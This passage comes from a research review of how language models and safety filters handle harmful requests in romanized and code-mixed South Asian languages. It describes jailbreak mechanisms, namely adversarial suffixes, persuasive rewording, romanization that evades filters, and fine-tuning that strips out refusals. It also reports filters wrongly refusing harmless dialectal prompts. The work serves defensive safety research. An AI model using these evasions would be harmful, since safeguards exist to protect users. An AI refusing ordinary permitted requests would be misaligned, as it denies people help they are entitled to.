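Some results for ordinary translations resemble the first case. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. When the researchers added the average difference between answered and refused harmful prompts to refused ones, the model answered 20% to 70% of them. Subtracting it from answered prompts restored nearly all the refusals. Ifebi and colleagues' measurements for Swahili also fit that case, since probes could detect harm that barely showed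 up along the refusal direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model may have recognized harm even when its refusal signal is weak. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting marker before the answer, using English prompts on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

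Harmful prompts that a model answered mostly resembled other harmful prompts at the end of the request, but by the last marker they resembled prompts that the model answered. Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the models mainly represent harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to refuse at the last marker. Leaving out the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

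Zhao and colleagues score harmfulness by comparing the activations at the end of the request with the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones, using the cosine of the angle between them:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

A positive score means the request looks more like a harmful one. The refusal score uses the same calculation at the last marker, with the averages for refused and answered prompts.

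To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals do different things, researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A typical harmless request was how to kill the lights in a room. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed Qwen2's answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it makes a model decline ordinary requests. This is better evidence of separate signals than the resemblance between activations, because only one of the two interventions generally changed the model's stated judgment.

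But models sometimes answer harmful requests that they do not internally represent as harmful. Among harmful requests answered without any jailbreak, the harm score was positive, indicating harm, for 94% in Llama 2, 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The cutoff of zero is a convention, so some of the remaining requests may still have carried a usable signal of harm.

Jailbreaks also differ in whether they affect the model's harm signal or its refusal signal. Random-looking suffixes mostly suppressed refusal and left the harm score positive. Persuasive rewording often turned the harm score negative, and in Llama 2 only 42% of successful persuasive prompts still registered as harmful. Romanization could resemble either type, because it keeps the wording, as a suffix does, but changes every token the model uses to work out the meaning.

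Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harm scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning can evidently change whether a model refuses a request without changing whether it recognizes the request as harmful. If ordinary safety training works similarly, a model could learn from pretraining that a romanized request is harmful but not learn from safety training to refuse it.

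This also limits what the multilingual refusal results show. The activations were taken from the markers after the request, where the refusal signal dominates. Poor separation there could mean that a model did not recognize the harm, or that it recognized the harm earlier but the refusal signal failed to develop. The multilingual study acknowledges that recognition of harm happens before the stage it measured.

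### Training safety where languages share meaning

If a model represents the same request similarly across languages at some layer, developers could attach safety training to that layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for such a layer by giving models the same requests in several languages. At each layer, they calculated one silhouette score with the activations grouped by meaning and another with them grouped by language. They chose the layer where the first score exceeded the second by the most:

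chosen layer = argmax [S_meaning − S_language]

Yang and colleagues call this layer the semantic bottleneck. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In earlier and later layers, prompts grouped mainly by language.

LASA, short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, next trains a small classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using activations at this layer. Finally, it trains the model to respond according to the classifier's result. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the system adds a sentence with that result and an instruction to refuse in the user's language.

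All the safety training used English, Chinese and Korean. The next table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in two other languages on MultiJail and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. The "best alternative" is the lowest rate among six ordinary training methods that used the same three languages.

| Model | Test set | Language | Before training | Best alternative | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
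| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MultiJail | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | Swahili | 58 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | Bengali | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | Swahili | 56 | 44 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiJail | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | Swahili | 86 | 56 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | Bengali | 52 | 14 | 16 |

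LASA helped most in Swahili, especially with Qwen. In Bengali, the best ordinary method did about as well as LASA on HarmBench. Ordinary refusal training therefore carried over better to Bengali than to Swahili, even though Bengali script was absent from the safety training and Swahili uses the same letters as English. The Swahili figures are less certain than the others because the automatic judge agreed with people on only 80% of the Swahili answers they checked, compared with 96.5% across all ten languages.

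The choice of layer mattered. With the classifier at Llama's last layer, the average rate of unsafe answers was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from the best ordinary method. This supports the idea that safety training generalizes better when it uses representations of meaning, though only for meaning the model can extract. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the classifier recognized harm in Swahili more accurately when the model had better general knowledge in Swahili, though the gains were smaller among the models with the best knowledge. LASA might therefore help much less for romanized Kannada, which Qwen3-32B often misunderstood in the triage study, than for romanized Hindi.

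Yang and colleagues tested ten languages, none of them romanized. Their closest test to changing only the surface form replaced words with emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words, LASA reduced unsafe answers from 29% to 3%. When the match was loose and the model had to infer the meaning, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. ORPO, an ordinary training method, did at least as well, with rates of 3% and 4%. Emoji are also a poor substitute for romanization because they don't show how words sound.

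### Components shared with English

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons that produce refusals in several languages. They defined a neuron as one row or column of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. They disabled single neurons and measured how much the model's output changed. For each language, they kept neurons with a large effect on harmful prompts and excluded those with a similarly large effect on ordinary prompts. They called neurons that met this test in both English and another language "shared safety neurons". These made up less than 0.3% of the total.

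A few months later, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Who Bridges Safety?* that single neurons are too narrow a unit of analysis. They traced links between neurons in adjacent layers, keeping pairs that were active together on harmful prompts or in which changing one neuron altered the other. They too compared each language's links with those for English. But they studied neurons in the feed-forward parts of the model, which process each token separately, so the two studies examined different components.

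Each study replaced or disabled these components and counted unsafe answers on a translated version of AdvBench. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Study | Model | All safety components for each language | Only those shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 25.9 | 9.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 6.3 |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 50.2 | 59.1 |
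| Miao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 21.3 |

Disabling randomly chosen components changed the rates by less than 3 points, so the selected ones clearly matter for refusal. It is less clear how much refusal depends on the shared ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, disabling the shared neurons had only about a third of the effect of disabling the full set in Qwen and a sixth in Llama, although the paper describes the effects as comparable. These fractions are approximate because the full-set averages include English and the shared-neuron averages do not. In the study by Miao and colleagues, disabling the shared links in Qwen did more damage than disabling all the safety links, which include the shared ones, so the effects of separate components evidently don't simply add up.

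Both studies also trained only the safety components, using translated refusals. Miao and colleagues compared the two methods on MultiJail. Gemma 2 9B's average rate of unsafe answers over five languages fell from 12.3% to 3.3% with the shared-neuron method and to 2.3% with their own. This test differs from LASA's because it used translated training data, while LASA kept most of the test languages out of safety training.

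Miao and colleagues argue that a model can understand a harmful request in a language other than English without the request reaching the pathways that support refusal. Their example is a model that correctly answers a factual question in another language but also complies with a harmful request in it. Answering one simple question is weak evidence that the model understood the harmful request, which may have been harder to understand. Neither study lists a romanized language among those it tested. Disabling components while a model processes native-script prompts can show which components matter for those prompts, but not whether the same components respond to romanized text.

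### Mixed Hindi-English and the test still missing

Aswal and Jaiswal's probes covered romanized Hindi-English prompts, but without Devanagari versions for comparison. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) made a related measurement on false answers instead of harmful requests. Singh trained probes on Hindi or English examples to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question about a passage was correct, then tested them on answers to Hinglish questions.

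Probes trained on Hindi or English scored an AUC of 0.876 to 0.991 on Hinglish across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in all six comparisons. In most cases, the score was within 0.05 of that of probes trained on Hinglish itself. At least some information about an answer's quality therefore seems to survive code-mixing.

The result may not hold equally well for romanized text. Singh made the Hinglish by replacing some Hindi nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones, apparently leaving the rest in Devanagari. The correctness labels are also doubtful. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. Mistral answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, even though the passages were in the prompt. A correct answer in English or romanized Hindi would have counted as wrong.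 If that happened often, the probes may have learned partly to predict which language or script the model would answer in.

None of these studies compares harm and refusal signals for the same requests in native and romanized script. That comparison would need matched harmful and harmless requests in both scripts, with romanized spellings that people actually use. Researchers could ask the model to restate each request, calculate Zhao and colleagues' two scores, and record whether the model refused. When the model refuses only the native-script version, the results for the romanized version would suggest whether the failure was in understanding the request, recognizing the harm, or triggering a refusal.

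| Understands the romanized request | Harm score | Refusal score | Step that probably fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | Low | Reading the text |
| Yes | Low | Low | Recognizing the harm |
| Yes | High | Low | Turning recognized harm into refusal |

Researchers could then test the cause with activation patching, by copying the activations at the end of a native-script request into the same position in its romanized version. If the model then refused, the later steps would be working and the romanized text would have failed to produce the right signal. If it still answered, they could repeat the copying at the formatting markers to see whether the failure lay between recognizing harm and refusing. They would also need to patch harmless requests in the same way to check that copying doesn't cause refusals. Running the experiment in both Hindi and Kannada would show whether the step that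 fails depends on how well the model reads the romanized text.

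## Safety filters across scripts

A safety filter is a classifier, separate from the chatbot's model, that checks the prompt before the model receives it or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks text it classifies as unsafe. A model's own refusal, by contrast, is part of the answer it writes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such filter, notes that developers can retrain or recalibrate a filter without changing the model. When a system has both a prompt filter and a model trained to refuse, either can stop a harmful request or wrongly reject a harmless one.

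Filters are often much smaller than the models they protect, partly because they have to run on every message. HaloGuard, for example, has versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. A small filter may have learned little about romanized text in pretraining, and its safety examples may include none. The larger model can then understand and answer a request that the filter could not interpret.

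There is some evidence that a safety filter can lose more accuracy on Arabizi than a larger general model does. Zbib and colleagues compared how well Qwen3Guard, a filter with 4 billion parameters, and Aya Expanse, a general model with 32 billion, identified refusals. Across all forms of Arabic, Qwen3Guard agreed with the human labels on 88.7% of answers and Aya on 91.0%. On Arabizi, the figures were 77.5% and 87.5%. However, the Arabizi sample was small, and recognizing a refusal is a different task from recognizing a harmful request.

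### Three multilingual filters on romanized Bengali

Kabir and colleagues ran the most direct test of filters on romanized prompts, giving three filters the Bengali prompts they had given to chatbots. The first was PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, which Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including Hindi. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (*IndicGuard*, 2026) built the second, with 4 billion parameters, by running English and Hindi safety data through Google Translate to cover ten Indian languages, including Bengali. Google Translate normally writes these languages in their native scripts, so its training data probably contained little or no romanized text. The third was Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters.

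The table shows the percentage of prompts each filter flagged. The figures for harmful requests combine the study's two most serious categories, which total 1,037 prompts.

| Filter | Harmful requests: Bengali script | Romanized | Safe prompts: Bengali script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 69 | 43 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 72 | 39 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 54 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

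PolyGuard and IndicGuard detected far fewer harmful requests after romanization. Llama Guard detected slightly more, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe prompts. In Bengali script, the three filters flagged harmful requests at rates 47 to 67 percentage points higher than safe prompts. Romanization reduced that gap to between 34 and 37 points, so even Llama Guard became worse at distinguishing harmful from safe text.

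The safe prompts should have been easy to pass, since 576 of the 698 are template-generated customer complaints about products. Llama Guard flagged about 138 of the romanized safe prompts, so at least 16 of those were ordinary complaints. IndicGuard's false-alarm rate of 10.6% is also much higher than the 0.00% that Bramhecha and colleagues report on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The two tests used different prompts, and Kabir and colleagues had to load the filter in a slightly different form, so the results don't directly contradict. But a perfect score on one set of harmless prompts evidently doesn't guarantee few false alarms on another.

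Code-mixing had little effect on the filters. The share of unsafe prompts they missed, including offensive ones, rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation service had missed most of Aswal and Jaiswal's respelled Hindi-English prompts, but those prompts were also in Latin letters.

Kabir and colleagues then calculated how often each chatbot would still comply with a harmful request if a filter screened its prompts. The results for GPT-4.1 mini are the most informative, because that model probably understood the romanized text.

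| Filter in front of GPT-4.1 mini | Harmful compliance, Bengali script (%) | Romanized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| PolyGuard | 20.3 | 32.4 |
| IndicGuard | 17.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30.7 | 27.9 |

With IndicGuard, romanization nearly doubled the compliance rate, because the model itself complied more often and the filter blocked a smaller share of the requests the model would have complied with. For Command A+, which apparently couldn't read romanized Bengali, compliance stayed below 12% with each of the three filters. A filter's weakness in romanized text therefore matters most when the model can read that text well.

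Using a larger model as the filter does not necessarily help. When Kabir and colleagues asked six chat models to classify the prompts, the models labeled 47.0% of the unsafe ones as safe in Bengali script and 63.4% after romanization. PolyGuard missed fewer unsafe prompts in Bengali script than any of them. Gemma 4 31B missed about half in either script, with 47.4% in Bengali script and 49.1% after romanization. Blocking the prompts that a chatbot itself labeled harmful lowered compliance by only about 5 points.

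### Consistency on Urdu hate speech

A study of Urdu hate speech appears to show the opposite effect of romanization. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift had five general models label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model also translated the posts into English and labeled its own translations. The study reports two scores:

label instability = posts whose label differs between Urdu and English ÷ all posts

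missed in Urdu = posts labeled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English ÷ all posts

The first score counts every change of label, while the second counts only changes in one direction.

| Model | Label instability (%) | Missed in Urdu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6 | 9.9 |

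These averages cover three datasets in Perso-Arabic script, one in romanized Urdu, and one that mixes romanized Urdu with English. For every model, instability was lowest on the two datasets in Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that romanized Urdu may share more words and tokens with English. They call the pattern suggestive because each Latin-letter form had only one dataset, and the mixed one was labeled for emotions, not harm.

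The comparison can't isolate the effect of script because the datasets contain different posts. One dataset may have more blunt insults, which keep the same label in any language, while another may have more posts that are hard to classify. To remove this difference, researchers would need to romanize the Perso-Arabic posts and have the models label both versions.

Both scores measure agreement with the model's own English label, not accuracy. A model that labeled every post normal in both languages would score 0% on each while missing all the hate speech. The English label is also not necessarily more accurate, since many of the changes in the two open models were from hateful or offensive in Urdu to normal in English.

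Translation quality also affects the scores. On 125 posts, the three commercial models had instability rates of 9.6% to 14.4% with their own translations, 12.0% to 15.2% with Google Translate, and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB, an open translation model. Some of the instability comes from changes in the English wording. Kara-Isitt and colleagues conclude that the models did not miss posts because they failed to understand them. However, a model that misread a post in Urdu could also translate it into something that sounds harmful.

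The Bengali results are better evidence about detection, because Kabir and colleagues gave the filters the same prompts in both scripts and scored the filters' outputs against fixed labels. The Urdu and Bengali studies measure different things, so romanized text could still produce more stable labels in Urdu and more missed harm in Bengali.

### Training on romanized examples

Kabir and colleagues also trained their own filter, BanglaShield, and tested whether it generalized across scripts. They started from MuRIL, a language model for Indian languages whose pretraining included pairs of native-script and transliterated text. They fine-tuned separate copies on 7,172 prompts in Bengali script, code-mixed, or romanized form, and another copy on all three. The table gives the F1 score, averaged with equal weight over four severity levels.

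| Test prompts | Trained on Bengali script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

A filter trained only on Bengali script lost more than half its score when tested on romanized versions of the prompts, and one trained only on romanized text lost 44% of its score on Bengali script. Both filters were built on MuRIL, which had seen both scripts in pretraining, but safety training in one script carried over poorly to the other. This is a clear case of mismatched generalization, at least in a small classifier. Latin letters are not inherently harder to classify, since the filter trained on romanized text did worse on Bengali script.

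Training on all three forms removed most of the gap without lowering any form's score. The combined filter has only 237 million parameters, yet it labeled fewer than 1% of romanized unsafe prompts as safe, compared with 60% for PolyGuard. Suitable training examples therefore mattered more than size.

However, the test favored BanglaShield. Its training and test prompts came from the same six sources, and the researchers labeled them using fixed rules based on each source's categories. For instance, every product complaint is labeled safe, while 102 of the 108 test prompts from BanglaSafe are in the two most serious categories. BanglaShield could therefore have learned to recognize the sources as well as the harm, while the other filters had no chance to learn the sources.

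The same program also romanized all the training and test prompts, so BanglaShield was neither trained nor tested on the varied spellings that people use. The language classifier that Benton and colleagues trained on program-romanized text was much less accurate on text that people had romanized, and a filter could lose accuracy in the same way.

BanglaShield raises false alarms more often than its overall scores suggest. Kabir and colleagues don't report how many safe prompts it flagged, but its other scores imply about 17 in Bengali script and 24 in romanized text. It classified every product complaint correctly, so all the false alarms came from the other 122 safe prompts, of which it flagged about 14% in Bengali script and 20% after romanization.

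If a script appears mostly in harmful training examples, a filter can learn to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a way to limit this error. Its developers paired harmful training prompts with harmless ones that had the same topic and similar vocabulary, and included both kinds in each of 46 languages. Filters for romanized text would need the same balance in their training data, with both harmful romanized prompts and harmless ones on sensitive topics.

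### Normalizing the text

Developers could instead convert every prompt to one script before filtering it, which would let them keep a filter trained on native script without needing romanized safety examples. But the filter's performance would depend on how well the converter works. In the triage study by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-4o's conversions restored almost all of the lost performance, while the fixed letter rules that Jawad and colleagues used for Bengali translation recovered almost none.

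Converting native script to Latin script is easier than the reverse because native spelling is more regular. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) describes a detector that romanizes all comments with IndicXlit, which it reports worked better than the other models its researchers tried. All the text is then in one script, but comments that users romanized themselves still vary in spelling.

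Replacing the original text with a Latin transliteration can also discard information that the classifier needs. *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages* (2024) found that language models almost always classified texts worst when given only the transliteration. Adding the transliteration beside the original helped Llama models, but not models in general. These were ordinary classification tasks in native scripts, so they don't show whether the same approach would help a filter classify text that users had romanized.

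### BanglaVeilGuard and its six forms

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, give the classifier both the original text and normalized versions of it. Their dataset contains 2,366 prompts. The 354 set aside for testing include 204 unsafe prompts, 89 safe ones and 61 "safe-sensitive" ones, which mention a sensitive subject but deserve a helpful answer.

The prompts come in six forms: standard Bengali, romanized Bengali, "Banglish" (romanized Bengali with some English nouns), Bengali script with English nouns, misspelled Bengali, and regional dialect. Simple rules produced every form except standard Bengali and regional dialect. The romanization often omits pronounced vowels. For example, it spells a form of the word "attackers" as *akrmnkarider* instead of the more natural *akromonkarider*. The dialectal prompts come from a separate hate speech dataset.

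For each prompt, the filter creates four additional versions. One standardizes Unicode characters, digits and punctuation. Another adds Bengali equivalents for common romanized words, a third marks the script of each part, and the last corrects frequent misspellings. The classifier then counts words, pairs of words, and strings of three to six characters in all the versions. Character strings help with variable spelling, since *kibhabe* and *kivabe*, two romanizations of the Bengali for "how", both contain *abe*.

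A logistic regression model turns these counts and some simpler features, such as the share of Latin letters, into three probabilities: unsafe, safe and safe-sensitive. Two thresholds decide what happens next:

refuse if P(unsafe) ≥ 0.43

otherwise review if 1 − (largest of the three probabilities) ≥ 0.45

otherwise pass the prompt to the chatbot

Under the second rule, a prompt passes only if the classifier assigns a probability above 55% to either safe or safe-sensitive alone. A prompt rated 40% unsafe, 35% safe and 25% safe-sensitive would go to review, although its total probability of being harmless is 60%. In the experiments, a prompt sent to review received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification and never reached the chatbot.

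The classifier also receives labels for the prompt's written form and script. In deployment, another program would have to supply these labels, and its mistakes could lower the filter's accuracy.

### Detection and refused harmless prompts

BanglaVeilGuard flagged 88.5% of the unsafe prompts and 20.0% of the allowed ones, compared with 55.2% and 13.3% for Qwen3Guard. Nemotron, an NVIDIA filter with 8 billion parameters, barely distinguished the two groups, flagging 41.7% of the unsafe prompts and 35.6% of the allowed ones.

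Hassan and Hossain say that these results cover all 354 test prompts, but the percentages fit a smaller set of 186, with 16 unsafe and 15 allowed prompts in each form. For example, 88.5% matches 85 of the 96 unsafe prompts in the smaller set, but no whole number out of the full set's 204. BanglaVeilGuard still has a large lead on the smaller set, but unlike the other two filters, it was trained on prompts that came from the same sources as the test prompts and were produced with the same rules.

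Some of the labels are also doubtful. One published example of an unsafe prompt is a question about whether the chatbot has safeguards against attacks that reveal its hidden instructions. The question seems harmless, but a filter would lose points for letting it through.

The review rule stopped a few more unsafe prompts and many more allowed ones. Judging by the reported rates, the filter seems to have flagged 85 unsafe and 18 allowed prompts, then sent another 5 unsafe and 20 allowed prompts to review. Chatbots using the filter refused or failed to answer between 39% and 44% of allowed prompts as a result, about twice the filter's own false alarm rate.

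The next table gives results by written form, in percent, for two chatbots with the filter. Only TigerLLM-1B's results fit the full test set. "Answered" means the scoring program found no refusal.

| Form | TigerLLM-1B: unsafe answered | Allowed refused | Claude Opus 4.8: unsafe answered | Allowed refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bengali | 7.3 | 33.3 | 6.2 | 40.0 |
| Romanized | 7.3 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 40.0 |
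| Banglish | 12.5 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Bengali script with English nouns | 13.0 | 35.3 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Misspelled | 9.8 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Dialectal | 7.1 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

The classifier did about as well on romanized prompts as on standard ones, which fits Kabir and colleagues' finding that a filter can handle both scripts if its training covers both. Hassan and Hossain don't report results without the normalized text, so the additional versions may have contributed little. The classifier could have learned the romanized strings directly from its training examples.

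The forms are hard to rank by safety because the samples are small. Claude's rates of 6.2% and 12.5% differ by one prompt out of 16, and their 95% confidence intervals, 1% to 28% and 4% to 36%, overlap widely.

The refusals of harmless dialectal prompts are a more serious problem. Of these prompts, 11 of 15 got no answer from Claude, and 17 of 28 got none from TigerLLM. Hassan and Hossain attribute this to the filter's uncertainty about regional speech. It may also matter that these prompts came from a different source. The published dialectal example is a comment about someone's behavior, not a request, so the filter may have been reacting to language typical of hate speech datasets.

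### Scores without the filter

Without BanglaVeilGuard, Claude Opus 4.8 had an "attack success rate" of 93.8% in both standard and romanized Bengali (15 of 16 prompts in each). That would be an unusually high rate for a commercial model released in 2026. In Kabir and colleagues' test, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with fewer than a third of harmful requests in either script.

The scoring method probably explains much of the difference. A program searched each answer for phrases that signal a refusal or a safe redirection, and counted any other answer to an unsafe prompt as a successful attack. Claude's answers often reached the limit of 128 tokens, and Hassan and Hossain acknowledge that this may have cut off refusals. But refusals often come in the first sentence, so the limit may not be the only cause. The program could also have missed refusals with unexpected wording, and a helpful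 answer to a harmless question mislabeled as unsafe would have counted as a successful attack.

Two small Bengali models, BanglaLLama and TituLLM, scored 100% in all six forms. Both had an overall accuracy of 48.4%, which is the share of allowed prompts in each form (15 of 31). Any model that never writes a refusal phrase would get these scores, even if it wrote nonsense. The scores therefore can't show whether the models understood romanized requests or gave harmful answers to them.

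TigerLLM-9B, the only unfiltered model with much variation between forms, answered 56.2% of the unsafe prompts in standard Bengali and 37.5% of the romanized ones. But it also refused 60.0% of the allowed prompts in romanized text, compared with 13.3% in standard Bengali, so it was more likely to refuse romanized prompts whether or not they were unsafe. With 16 unsafe prompts in each form, the confidence intervals overlap widely.

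These problems also affect the filter's main result, a fall in Claude's attack success rate from 93.8% to 6.3%. If Claude would have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway, the filter prevented far fewer harmful answers than that fall suggests. The filter's effect on allowed prompts is easier to measure, with refusals rising from 2 of 90 to 40 of 90.
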